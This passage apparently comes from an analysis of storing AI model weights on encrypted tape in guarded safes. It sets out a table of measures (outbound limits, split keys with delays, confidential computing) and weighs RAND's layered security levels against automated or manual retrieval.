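| Outbound limit | Use in place, theft of media | 83 minutes before use in place | Someone must load the tape before anyone can use the model |
| Split key with a wait | The readable copy after release | 83 more minutes | A thief needs the cartridge as well as the key |
| Confidential computing | Unauthorised use, flaws in the chip | 83 minutes before the model can run | No route from the network to the weights between uses |

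The best case for the proposal depends on the last column. At the higher levels, RAND wants several independent layers of security, each of which would still hold if every other layer had failed completely. A robotic library fails this test, because an intruder with full control of the software only has to wait for the drive. A cartridge in a guarded safe passes against network attackers, because it would stay out of their reach even if the chips, the key server and the outbound limit all had unknown flaws.

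Thiergart and colleagues hope that developers will be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Some of the chips it requires don't exist yet, so live models can't have that protection until they do. A developer could give a withheld or retired model much of the same protection this month by encrypting the weights, splitting the key and putting two tape cartridges in separate safes. This would make the weights less convenient to use, but that matters little when hardly anyone uses them.

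The objection is that this differs from the proposal, which specifies automated retrieval. If retrieval stays automated, an encrypted disk on an isolated network with a tight outbound limit and a 24-hour hold on the key gives a longer delay and leaves fewer portable copies to guard. If retrieval is manual, the tape's slowness adds no protection, because a fast solid-state drive unplugged and locked in the same safe would be just as isolated from the network.
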